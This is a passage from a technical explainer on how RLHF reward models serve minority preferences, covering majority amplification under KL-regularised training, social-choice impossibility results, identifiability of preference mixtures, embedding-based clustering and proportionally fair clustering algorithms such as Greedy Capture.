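Clustering barely helps the minority on the issue that sets it apart, and it introduces an error on the main dispute, where there was none before. The camps gain a lot, so a developer could not conclude from an overall improvement in predictive accuracy that the minority is any better off.

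*MaxMin-RLHF* acknowledges that if one model must serve everyone, someone still has to decide how to combine the groups' rewards, even when those rewards are perfectly separated.

### How optimisation amplifies a majority

As the 70/30 email example showed, training a language model on a reward can widen the split that the reward records. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove by how much. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$, the fitted rewards satisfy $e^{r(y)-r(y')} = p/(1-p)$. Putting this into the formula for the ideal trained model gives

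$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

With a 60/40 split, a penalty of $\tau = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the odds of the majority's answer are $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$ to 1, so it appears 98.3% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set the penalty between 0.01 and 0.1.

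| Raters' split | Majority answer at $\tau=1$ | at $\tau=0.1$ | at $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

This step does far more damage than the averaging. In the email example, the pooled score gap was wrong by 2.19 for the minority and 1.40 for the majority, so the minority's error was less than twice the majority's. After training with $\tau=0.1$, the model writes the formal draft 99.97% of the time. The exact formula then gives an alignment gap of 1.39 for the minority and 0.0004 for the majority.

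A single reward amplifies the more frequent choice in the pooled data, which need not be the larger group's favourite. If 60% of people choose the formal draft 55% of the time and the other 40% choose the casual one 90% of the time, the formal draft gets only 37% of the pooled choices. The trained model then writes it about 0.5% of the time. So a single reward favours the larger group when both groups choose about equally consistently, but a smaller group can prevail if its choices are much more consistent.

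Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts, one that encourages varied output and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the first part has a weight of 1 and the starting model favours neither answer, a 60/40 split among raters produces a 60/40 split in the output. In their experiments, settings between this and standard training worked best, partly because some disagreement is error. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and much of that is probably noise, which amplifying the majority's preference helps remove. Proportional output also helps individual users only partly, since someone in the 40% still gets the other group's answer 60% of the time.

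### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

With three or more answers, there may be no single reward that fits the pooled preferences. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these proportions as an example. Score gaps around a loop must add up to zero, but matching each two-thirds majority requires a gap of $\ln 2$, for a total of $3\ln 2$. The best-fitting reward scores all three answers equally, which predicts an even split on every pair.

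A more powerful reward model doesn't solve this. Coarse features wrongly treat different answers as the same, which hides cycles, while finer features reduce that error but expose more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail.

Arrow's theorem, from the 1950s, puts such problems in general form. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to RLHF. It says that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

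- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- The collective ranking has no cycles.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

A reward model can't produce cycles, so it has to break another condition. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that if every answer can receive any score, Bradley-Terry training breaks the second condition because it ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the average probability of beating a randomly drawn competitor. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, and the developer adds a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. A still beats each rival 60% of the time. B now beats A 40% of the time and its copy 100% of the time, for an average of 70%, so B gets the higher reward although nobody has changed their mind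 about A and B. In practice, shared parameters tie a model's scores together, and then even the first condition can fail. Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that a linear reward can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

These results don't show that minorities in particular lose out, since the majority loses in the example with the copy. By Arrow's theorem, every way of building one collective ranking has some such defect, so choosing among them is partly a value judgment. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a large literature on what becomes possible when one weakens the conditions. Amartya Sen proved a related theorem, that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let two people each decide a private matter of their own. Mishra draws a stronger conclusion from it, recommending models aligned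 to particular groups. This avoids the conflict to the extent that users no longer have to share one outcome.

### What one comparison per person hides

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training on comparisons at least produces high average utility. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A person whose utilities for two answers differ by $d$ picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\kappa d)$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably choices follow utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

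If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

even with unlimited people. The proof hides an intense minority. At $\kappa=5$, suppose about 20% of people have utility 1 for answer $a$ and 0 for everything else, while the others have utility 0 for $a$ and 0.1 for everything else. The minority's near-certain votes for $a$ exactly offset the majority's hesitant votes against it, so every pair of answers splits 50/50. Answer $a$ yields 2.5 times the average utility of any alternative, but when there are many alternatives, no method can pick it out from the votes.

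RLHF does worse than this minimum. Its distortion is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large and nothing limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Adding such a limit can make the distortion grow exponentially in $\kappa$, because the reward may fit the pairs that raters compared most often but misrank the few answers the model can still choose between.

Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee for average utility, but it can still give a minority nothing. Instead of using a reward, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average in pairwise votes. With two answers, a 60/40 split and no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, that mix contains only the majority's answer.

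Collecting more comparisons from each person can also help, but only if the method keeps track of which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds for RLHF and Nash learning however many comparisons each person gives, because both pool the votes. When a method keeps each person's answers together, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preference types under some structural conditions, according to Halpern and colleagues.

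Developers can also stop giving everyone the same mix of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers two equally common types of user who each value only their own favourite of two answers. Any fixed mix yields an average utility of ½, while a model given the user's type achieves 1. The paper's algorithm trains one model that takes group membership as an input and meets the optimal bound for every named group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. But the groups must be known in advance, and the error depends on how many raters each one has. For the same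 accuracy, a group with 2% of the raters needs a total dataset 25 times as large as a group with 50%.

### When one reward is enough

One reward is enough when the groups favour the same answers, even if some prefer them more strongly. If the email minority chose the formal draft 60% of the time instead of 20%, the theorem would still give a positive lower bound on the mismatch, but training on the pooled reward would lower that group's reward by only 0.002, compared with 1.39 before. It is therefore useful to check whether a group's own reward ranks a different answer first, not just whether its choice probabilities differ from the average.

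One reward can also serve people who disagree if the prompt shows what each of them wants. The function $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt $x$, so a request for a casual email already distinguishes people who want one from people who don't. When a question has only two answers, optimising a single reward less strongly can be enough if the aim is only for the minority's answer to appear some of the time.

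A developer needs more than one reward function when groups favour different answers to the same prompt and each user should get the answer that suits them. A single function that takes the group as an input is equivalent here to a separate function for each group. Either way, the developer must know each rater's group or infer it from several comparisons by the same person.

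## Why small groups are hard to find in preference data

Inferring people's groups from their comparisons can fail no matter how many people take part. Suppose half of a population ranks three email drafts formal, neutral, casual, and the other half ranks them casual, neutral, formal. Every pair of drafts then splits 50/50. The same splits would appear in a population where nobody cares how the email is written. If each person judges only one pair, the two populations produce the same data, so the groups are not statistically identifiable.

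### What an even split can mean

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three populations that all produce an evenly split vote. In its model, people with no preference pick at random when the form requires a choice.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
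| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose one answer, half the other | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When votes are divided, a developer should average them if individuals are wavering, learn separate rewards if people have a lasting disagreement, and ask a better question if nobody has a preference. A single vote from each person can't show which of these is the case. Even a 70/30 vote is compatible with 60% of people having no preference and choosing at random, because half of them plus the 40% who prefer the winning answer make 70%.

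Two answers from the same person reveal a lasting split. Code the two choices as 1 and −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their average answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers. In any population that splits 70/30, two people disagree 42% of the time. The gap is zero if everyone wavers equally, because each person then contradicts themselves just as often, and it is the full 42 points if nobody wavers.

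When groups have different preferences, two people chosen at random disagree more often than one person who answers the same question twice, but this gap is small if one group is small. If a share $p$ of people differs from the rest by $\delta$ in the probability of choosing an answer, the gap is $2p(1-p)\delta^2$. Suppose one group picks the formal draft 90% of the time and the other 20%. If the groups are equal in size, the gap is 24.5 percentage points, and asking about 13 people twice makes it larger than two standard errors. If the second group is only 2% of people, the gap is 1.9 points, and the same test takes about 1,600 people, even if the developer already knows exactly how often different people disagree.

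Two answers per person also can't distinguish a small group with very different preferences from a larger group with mildly different ones. A 2% group that differs by 70 points produces the same gap as a 20% group that differs by about 25. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, identify this as the main difficulty in a simpler problem, finding a biased coin in a bag of two kinds of coin. With exactly two groups, the three unknowns are the minority's share and each group's choice probability, and determining them takes a third answer per person.

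When people are asked twice, the formula assumes that their second answer doesn't depend on their first, so people who remember and repeat their first answer will look more settled than they are. A lasting difference between people may also come from how they read the instructions rather than from their values.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that a developer can estimate how much rewards vary between types of people without repeating a question. They first prove that no standard estimator can recover this variance from anonymous comparisons. They then train a model on pairs of judgments by the same person, possibly about different prompts, to predict how often one person would make both choices. The model can estimate how often someone would make the same choice twice, and from that the variance of choice probabilities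 between people. Dividing that variance by the squared slope of $\sigma$ at the average score gap approximates the variance of rewards. For a 70/30 mix of the two email groups, the formula gives 3.0 and the true variance is 2.7.

### Why a third option helps

Another solution is to let people choose among more answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one binary comparison per person can be too little to identify the different types of people, while one choice among three answers can be enough. The paper also presents EM-DPO, which uses expectation-maximisation to sort people into types and trains a language model for each type directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

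For example, suppose half the people score the formal, neutral and casual email drafts at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half reverse the scores. Comparisons between any two drafts then split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose their favourite of the three, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, the neutral draft gets 12% of the choices and the others get 44% each, whereas indifferent people would choose each draft a third of the time.

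There is a catch, because a population that simply disliked neutral emails could produce the same 44/12/44 split. The proof excludes this by assuming that rewards are linear. If formality is the only feature and the neutral draft lies midway between the others, no single person can score it below both, so only a mixed population can make it the least popular. The full theorem, which Fox and colleagues proved for economic choice models in 2012, has these conditions:

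- Each person's reward is linear in known features, $\beta^\top\psi(x,y)$, and only the weights $\beta$ differ between people.
- Each person chooses from at least three answers.
- The weights are independent of the features, so the answers people see don't depend on their type.
- The features of each answer can take any value in an open set that contains zero.
- The average sizes $m_l = \mathbb{E}\|\beta\|^l$ are finite and satisfy $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$, which rules out distributions with too many extreme weights.

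Under the theorem's conditions, three-way choices from an unlimited number of people determine the whole distribution of $\beta$. One condition is that the answers' features vary freely in every direction, which is hard to achieve with text written by a language model. The theorem also gives no sample size, so a developer can't use it to work out how many people are needed to detect a 2% group.

Many binary comparisons per person would also work. A person's choice probabilities determine $\beta$ if the feature differences between the answers they compare span every direction. But this takes at least as many comparisons as the reward has weights, and we would need to know the choice probabilities for each comparison, not just observe one choice.

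### When binary choices are enough

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that anonymous binary comparisons of at least five items almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types. Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that binary comparisons are insufficient regardless of dataset size is too strong in general, because their counterexample needs two groups of exactly equal size with exactly opposite weights.

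Counting unknowns shows why five items are needed. With $n$ items, each of the two types has $n-1$ free scores, and the mixing share brings the total to $2n-1$ unknowns. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs has one observed probability, which gives one equation. Four items therefore give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten equations for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that if the solution is unique in one suitable numerical example, it is unique in nearly all others. They then checked one such example by computer.

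"Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero, a property that *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) calls generic identifiability. One exception is a population split into equal halves with exactly opposite preferences. Mixtures close to an exception are identifiable in theory, but identifying them takes enormous samples. If the opposing email groups hold 51% and 49% of people, the formal draft beats the neutral one 50.8% of the time and the casual one 51.0% of the time. A population in which everyone shares the same very weak preferences could also produce the 50.8%, but the formal draft would then beat the casual one 51.5% of the time. Telling 51.0% from 51.5% takes tens of thousands of votes on that pair alone.

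The theorem also doesn't cover mixtures of three or more types, and it requires at least five answers that people compare with one another, whereas many preference datasets offer two answers per prompt. Fitting software returns groups even when the data don't determine them. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), which studies a version of the problem with full rankings, therefore warns against overinterpreting the fitted parameters.

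### Twenty people in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people make five comparisons each, and 20 of them belong to a minority. The minority then supplies 100 of the 5,000 comparisons. The developer has to identify these 20 people and then learn their reward function.

In the easiest case, all five comparisons concern the issue that divides the groups, and the developer already knows that the majority picks the formal draft 90% of the time and the minority 20%. With priors that match the group sizes, the algorithm places someone in the minority cluster only if they pick the casual draft at least four times, so the cluster includes about 15 of the 20 minority members. With equal priors, three casual choices are enough. The cluster then includes about 19 minority members, but also eight people from the majority, who make up nearly a third of it.

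If only one of the five comparisons involves the issue, 16 minority members and 98 majority members choose the casual draft. Someone who chooses it is then about six times as likely to belong to the majority as to the minority.

Learning the reward is hard even when the developer knows who the 20 are. For a linear reward with $d$ features, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, cite a bound on the estimation error that, apart from constants and a small correction, is proportional to

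$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_u}}$$

where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. The majority has 4,900 comparisons and the minority 100, so the minority's bound is seven times as large. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons. To collect 1,000 comparisons from the minority at five per person, a developer could recruit 10,000 people at random or find another 180 members. If the group's share were 1% instead of 2%, random recruitment would take 20,000 people, while the targeted approach would still need 200 members in all.

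### Borrowing data from other groups

Groups that disagree about one thing usually agree about others, so a developer can learn what they share from everyone. In SharedRep-RLHF, each group's reward weights are $\theta_u = Bw_u$. The matrix $B$ describes $K$ traits that all groups share, and $w_u$ is how much group $u$ cares about each. With 200 reward features and five traits, the minority's 100 comparisons have to determine five numbers instead of 200.

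Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for this method that shrinks as the total number of comparisons $N$ grows, whatever the group's size. In the example, using 5,000 comparisons instead of 100 would make the bound about seven times smaller if the constants are equal. But the bound can't hold as stated for very small groups, because it would guarantee the same accuracy for a group that supplied no comparisons, even though nothing in the data would then determine $w_u$.

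Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a more plausible account for individuals in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. In their error bound, one part shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and another shrinks only as the person provides more comparisons. They also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case loss below a constant times $\sqrt{k/N_p}$, where $k$ is the number of personal weights and $N_p$ is the number of comparisons per person.

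The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the minority of 20, if its members all share one reward. Squared error is roughly the number of unknowns divided by the number of comparisons. A separate reward has 200 unknowns and 100 comparisons, a ratio of 2. With shared traits, the 1,000 unknowns in $B$ are estimated from all 5,000 comparisons and the five weights from the minority's 100, for a total of 0.25. Squared error is then eight times smaller, so the error itself is a little under three times smaller, rather than seven.

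Sharing helps least with the preferences that distinguish the minority. If only the minority cares about some trait, its 100 comparisons are the main evidence that the trait exists. Park and colleagues assume in their proof that people's weights vary about equally along every dimension. With ten dimensions, each should account for about a tenth of the total variation, but a value that matters to 2% of people accounts for much less. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by giving the simulated groups a taste in common.

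Park and colleagues also analyse clustering, where each cluster gets its own reward. As the number of clusters grows, the sampling error in their bound rises and the mismatch between people and their clusters falls. The mismatch is an average over everyone, so a badly served 2% group adds little to it. A developer who chooses the number of clusters by minimising this bound may therefore leave that group without its own cluster, much as k-means does.

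### Distances that follow wording instead of stance

Some systems compare what people write instead of how they vote. A text encoder turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the system treats statements with nearby embeddings as similar opinions. But developers usually train encoders to recognise texts on the same topic, so statements from opposing sides of a debate can have nearby embeddings.

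*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tests how well distances between embeddings predict agreement. It uses 11 datasets from online consultations and surveys, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Each test compared a participant's own text with two statements they had rated differently, and checked whether the higher-rated statement was closer to the text. Random guessing would be right half the time.

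They also built 875 harder tests by having a language model rewrite participants' texts in two ways. One version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. For example, one participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The reversed version, which changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while the version that kept the opinion scored only 0.82.

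| Encoder | Accuracy on participants' real ratings | Accuracy on rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |

Blair and colleagues conclude that the encoders succeed on real ratings almost entirely because people with similar opinions use similar words. The rewritten texts were designed to fool the encoders, so the error rates on them don't measure how often an encoder obscures a real group. But accuracy on real ratings is also low.

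Errors in measured distance can keep a minority from getting its own centre. In the earlier example of two camps at a distance of 1 from the middle, a 10% minority gets its own k-means centre if it is more than 3.16 from the main axis. A minority at 4 would qualify, but an encoder that registers only half of its disagreement puts it at 2, and k-means then groups it with a larger camp. Differences in writing style can also spread out a majority camp so much that k-means places a centre there instead of at the minority.

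Training can correct much of this. Blair and colleagues trained the encoders to follow opinion over wording, using artificial examples in which the two conflict. This raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy to 80.0% on the rewritten texts and 68.6% on real ratings. BGE-large and all-mpnet-base also improved, but only to 32.8% and 27.4% on the rewritten texts, so they still chose the reversed opinion most of the time.

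Votes on the topic itself helped more. Blair and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and used participants' votes to learn a projection onto 20 dimensions for each topic. This reached 77.6% on real ratings and 81.1% on rewritten texts, and it needed only about 50 labelled examples to outperform the retrained encoder. The original embeddings therefore do contain information about stance, but ordinary distances between them mostly reflect other differences between the texts.

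These averages could still hide a small group. If the projection were right 78% of the time for most people but no better than guessing for 2% of them, overall accuracy would fall by only about half a point. The projection also learns from pooled votes and keeps a limited number of dimensions, so it may drop one that matters to few people. The tests also compare distances for only one participant at a time, whereas clustering adds up distances across people. Using votes directly avoids the encoder but introduces other distortions, because a platform has to decide how to treat votes that people didn't cast.

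A fairness constraint on clustering relies on the distances the encoder produces. Suppose 200 people in 1,000 share a stance, and a rule guarantees a centre to any group of that size whose members are close together. If the encoder places the 200 far apart, among opponents who use the same words, no centre is close to all of them and the rule doesn't protect them. It may instead give a centre to 200 people who write alike but disagree with one another.

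## Proportional fairness and the size a group must reach

Chen and colleagues proposed a rule that entitles large enough groups to a centre, whereas minimising total distance entitles nobody to one. If $k$ centres serve $n$ people, any $n/k$ of them can claim a centre at a location that would suit all of them better than their current centres.

*Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited* (Micha and Shah, 2020) illustrates the rule with a city of 10,000 people and ten distant communities of 100 people each. Given 11 parks, k-means places one in the city and one in each community. If every group of 1,000 people can claim a park, the city can claim ten, which leaves one for all the communities together. The rule ends the overcrowding in the city, but the small communities lose nine of their ten parks.

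### Blocking coalitions and two quotas

Let $D_i(X)$ again be the distance from person $i$ to the nearest centre in the chosen set $X$. A group $S$ is a blocking coalition if it is large enough to deserve a centre and there is an available centre $y$ with

$$\alpha\, d(i,y) < D_i(X) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

With $\alpha = 1$, any improvement counts, and a set of centres with no blocking coalition is in the core. With a larger $\alpha$, a coalition blocks only if $y$ is more than $\alpha$ times closer for every member, and a set of centres with no such coalition is in the $\alpha$-core. A clustering in the 2-core can therefore leave a large group badly served, as long as no single alternative centre would more than halve the distance for every member.

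Most research on clustering uses the Hare quota, which is at least $n/k$ people. Kellerhals and Peters (2025), in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion*, point out that the smaller Droop quota, which is more than $n/(k+1)$ people, also works. Scottish council elections use a version of it. With 1,000 people and four centres, the Hare quota is 250 and the Droop quota is 201. A quota of 200 would be too low, because five separate groups could each claim one of the four centres.

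The two quotas differ most when $k$ is small. With one centre, a Droop coalition needs only a majority, but a Hare coalition has to include everyone. Under the Hare quota, a centre is therefore in the core unless another one is better for every person.

### Why the core can be empty

With one centre and the Droop quota, a centre is in the core if no majority prefers another centre. Majority preferences can form a cycle that leaves no centre in the core. Suppose three people make the same nine comparisons and a developer can deploy only one of three reward functions. The table gives the number of comparisons on which each person disagrees with each reward function.

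| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Person 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

If the developer deploys A, persons 2 and 3 could both halve their disagreements by switching to B. If it deploys B, persons 1 and 3 could halve theirs by switching to C, and if it deploys C, persons 1 and 2 could halve theirs by switching to A. The $\alpha$-core is therefore empty for every $\alpha$ below 2.

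Chen and colleagues' counterexample for the Hare quota has six people, in two trios like this one placed very far apart, and three centres. The quota is two people, and one of the trios gets at most one centre, so two of its members can halve their distance to a centre. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, generalise this construction by proving that enough distant copies of an example turn any impossibility under the Droop quota into one under the Hare quota.

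The restricted choice of rewards causes the problem in the table. Its numbers imply that any two of the three people disagree on exactly six comparisons. A fourth reward that sided with the majority on every comparison would disagree with each person three times, and no reward could disagree with two of them fewer than three times each. If the developer could train that fourth reward, it would be in the core.

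### Greedy Capture

Since an exact solution may not exist, the practical aim is a clustering in the $\alpha$-core for a small $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Capture, works as follows:

1. Put a ball of radius zero around every possible centre and grow all the balls at the same speed.
2. When a ball contains a quota of unassigned people, open a centre there and assign those people to it.
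3. Keep growing the balls around open centres, and assign any unassigned people they reach to those centres.
4. Stop when everyone has a centre.

Each opening uses up a quota of people, so the algorithm never opens more than $k$ centres.

To prove the algorithm's guarantee, suppose a quota-sized group would prefer a centre $y$ that the algorithm didn't open, and let $r$ be the distance from $y$ to the group's farthest member, $j$. When the balls reached radius $r$, the one around $y$ covered the whole group. Since $y$ didn't open, another centre $x$ must have captured some member $i$ by then, so $x$ is at most $r$ away from $i$.

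Let $a$ be the distance from $i$ to $y$. Moving to $y$ brings $i$ at most $r/a$ times closer. For $j$, the triangle inequality says that the direct distance to $x$ is no longer than the detour through $y$ and $i$, which is at most $r + a + r$. Moving to $y$ therefore brings $j$ at most $2 + a/r$ times closer. These two limits can't both be large, because one rises with $r/a$ and the other falls. With $t = r/a$, they are equal when

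$$t = 2 + \frac{1}{t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = 1+\sqrt{2} \approx 2.414$$

At least one member of the group therefore gets no more than 2.414 times closer, and the complaint fails at that factor.

Greedy Capture can leave some of its centres unused. Chen and colleagues note that with groups of 60% and 40%, it may serve only the larger one. With two centres, the Hare quota is 50%, so the larger group opens a centre and too few people remain to open another before the first centre's ball reaches them. Under the Droop quota, which is just over a third here, the 40% group opens its own centre. Kellerhals and Peters show that the algorithm's guarantee holds for any whole-number quota above $n/(k+1)$, so choosing the lower quota does not weaken the proven factor.

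### How close to the core a clustering can get

The best possible factor depends on how people's positions are arranged and where centres may go. The table gives the known limits for the Hare quota.

| Setting | Factor that some clustering always achieves | Factor below which there are counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Line or tree, any point may be a centre | 1 | none |
| Euclidean space, any point may be a centre | 2 | 1.155 |
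| Any metric, everyone's own position may be a centre | 2 | 2 |
| Any metric, restricted centres | 2.414 | 2.1508 |

On a line, placing a centre at every $n/k$-th person from left to right leaves no quota-sized group with a better alternative. Exact proportionality would therefore always be possible if all disagreement ran along a single left-right axis. Micha and Shah extend this to trees, with an algorithm that starts from the outermost branches and opens a centre whenever a branch holds a quota of people.

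They also prove that Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2 in Euclidean space. The people who are more than $\rho$ times closer to $y$ than to $x$ all lie inside a ball smaller than the triangle inequality alone would imply. If a quota-sized group were more than twice as close to $y$ as to $x$, Greedy Capture would have captured it earlier with a ball centred among its members. This argument depends on Euclidean geometry. Under L1 distance, which is the sum of the differences along each axis, Greedy Capture's worst case is still 2.414.

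For seven years, the best possible factor for general metrics was known only to lie between 2 and 2.414. In June 2026, Cookson and colleagues raised the lower end to 2.1508 by computer search. They first proved that they only needed to look for majority cycles with one centre to place and no more distinct positions than candidate centres, which made the search small enough for an optimisation program. They also worked out by hand a simpler example with six candidate centres that rules out any factor below 2.1019.

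These examples depend on forbidding centres at some people's own positions. In *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (August 2026), the same three researchers, Cookson, Deltl and Oh, prove that if everyone's own position may be a centre, a clustering in the 2-core always exists, even under the Droop quota. No factor smaller than 2 can be guaranteed in general.

OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 Sol generated the proof. It failed when the researchers first posed the whole problem, but it solved the case of a single centre. They then gave it that solution and suggested looking for a similar strategy for any number of centres, which it found. The researchers checked the proof and rewrote it for clarity.

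The proof first replaces whole centres with fractions. A fractional clustering spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible centres, so a whole centre has weight $1/k$. Each person's radius is that of the smallest ball around them that holds a quota's share of the weight. Scarf's theorem, a 1967 result in game theory, gives conditions under which some outcome leaves no coalition able to do better on its own. Those conditions hold here, so there is a fractional clustering in which no group can shrink every member's radius by placing weight equal to its share of the population elsewhere.

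The second step turns the fractions into whole centres. It goes through the people from the smallest radius to the largest and opens a centre at each person's position, unless their ball overlaps the ball of someone already chosen. The chosen balls don't overlap, and each holds more than $1/(k+1)$ of the weight, so there are at most $k$ of them. Anyone passed over has a ball that overlaps an earlier one of equal or smaller radius, so they have a centre within twice their radius. If some $y$ were less than half as far from each member of a quota-sized group as that member's nearest centre, then $y$ would be nearer to each member than that member's radius. Placing the group's weight at $y$ would shrink all their radii, which the first step rules out.

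This doesn't yet give developers an efficient algorithm. The second step is fast, but finding the outcome that Scarf's theorem guarantees is PPAD-complete in general, which means computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. This particular problem may be easier, but Cookson and colleagues leave that open. Greedy Capture is efficient when the list of possible centres is finite, but its worst case is 2.414 even if everyone's position is on the list.

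When there are too many possible centres to list, a developer can run Greedy Capture on people's positions alone. *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (2023) shows that the result is within a factor of 3, even when a blocking coalition can choose any centre in the space.

The difficulty comes from using distances. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) prove in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that an exact core always exists when voters approve or disapprove of each candidate and want as many approved candidates elected as possible. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding it under both quotas.

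### The three camps under a quota

The earlier example has two camps of 45% each and a 10% minority at distance 3 from the middle. K-means with three centres gives each group its own centre.

Greedy Capture opens a centre on each camp at radius zero, because each camp holds 45% of people, which is above either quota. The remaining 10% are too few to meet a quota, so the algorithm never opens its third centre. The balls around the two camps grow until they reach the minority, 3.16 away. The result is in the exact core, because nobody in the camps can do better and the minority is too small to object alone.

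Under either quota, the minority has no claim to a centre until $k = 10$, however far it is from the middle. K-means, by contrast, would give it a centre even with $k = 2$ if it were 300 away instead of 3.

A developer can improve the minority's outcome and stay in the core by placing the unused third centre on the minority. Adding a centre never moves anyone further from their nearest one, so it can't create a blocking coalition. But the definition of the core doesn't require the developer to do this.

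In other cases, proportionality requires leaving an outlier without its own centre. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two pairs of people occupy positions one unit apart, and two other individuals are remote. Three centres serve these six people, so the quota is two. Each pair can claim a centre at its own position, which leaves one centre for the two remote people. Raising $\alpha$ doesn't make the k-means solution acceptable, because a pair without its own centre could reduce its distance to zero by claiming one.

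The same principle protects compact groups that k-means neglects. In the earlier example, k-means makes two tight groups share a centre. Greedy Capture first opens a centre in each of these groups, because small balls are enough to cover them. The wide group gets the last centre once a ball is large enough to cover it.

### Disagreement as a distance

To apply these results to reward models, a developer has to define a distance between a person and a reward function. A simple choice is the share of comparisons on which they disagree. If someone makes 20 comparisons and the reward function scores the rejected answer higher in five of them, the distance is 25%.

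This distance obeys the triangle inequality if everyone judges the same comparisons and every person and reward picks one answer in each. This is because whenever two of them pick different answers, any third must disagree with at least one of them. Two different rewards have a distance of zero if they pick the same answer in every comparison, but this doesn't affect the proofs.

If people judge different comparisons, the inequality can fail. Suppose one rater judges only emails and another judges only answers about religion, and two rewards agree about emails but always disagree about religion. Both rewards can be at distance 0 from the first rater, while one is at distance 0 from the second rater and the other is at distance 1. The detour used in the proof of Greedy Capture then has length 0, but the direct distance from the second rater to the other reward is 1. A developer can fill in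 the missing judgments with predicted choices, but the guarantee then applies only to the predictions.

Rankings raise the same issue. In their work on ranking compression, Halpern and colleagues suggest using the Kendall-tau distance for proportional clustering. It counts the pairs of answers that two rankings put in opposite orders. This is a true metric if everyone ranks the same answers, but Halpern and colleagues caution that annotators sometimes supply only a few pairwise comparisons. If the developer knows only how each person orders the candidate centres from nearest to furthest, Kellerhals and Peters show that a factor of $2+\sqrt5 \approx 4.24$ is still achievable. No method that uses only this information can guarantee a smaller factor.

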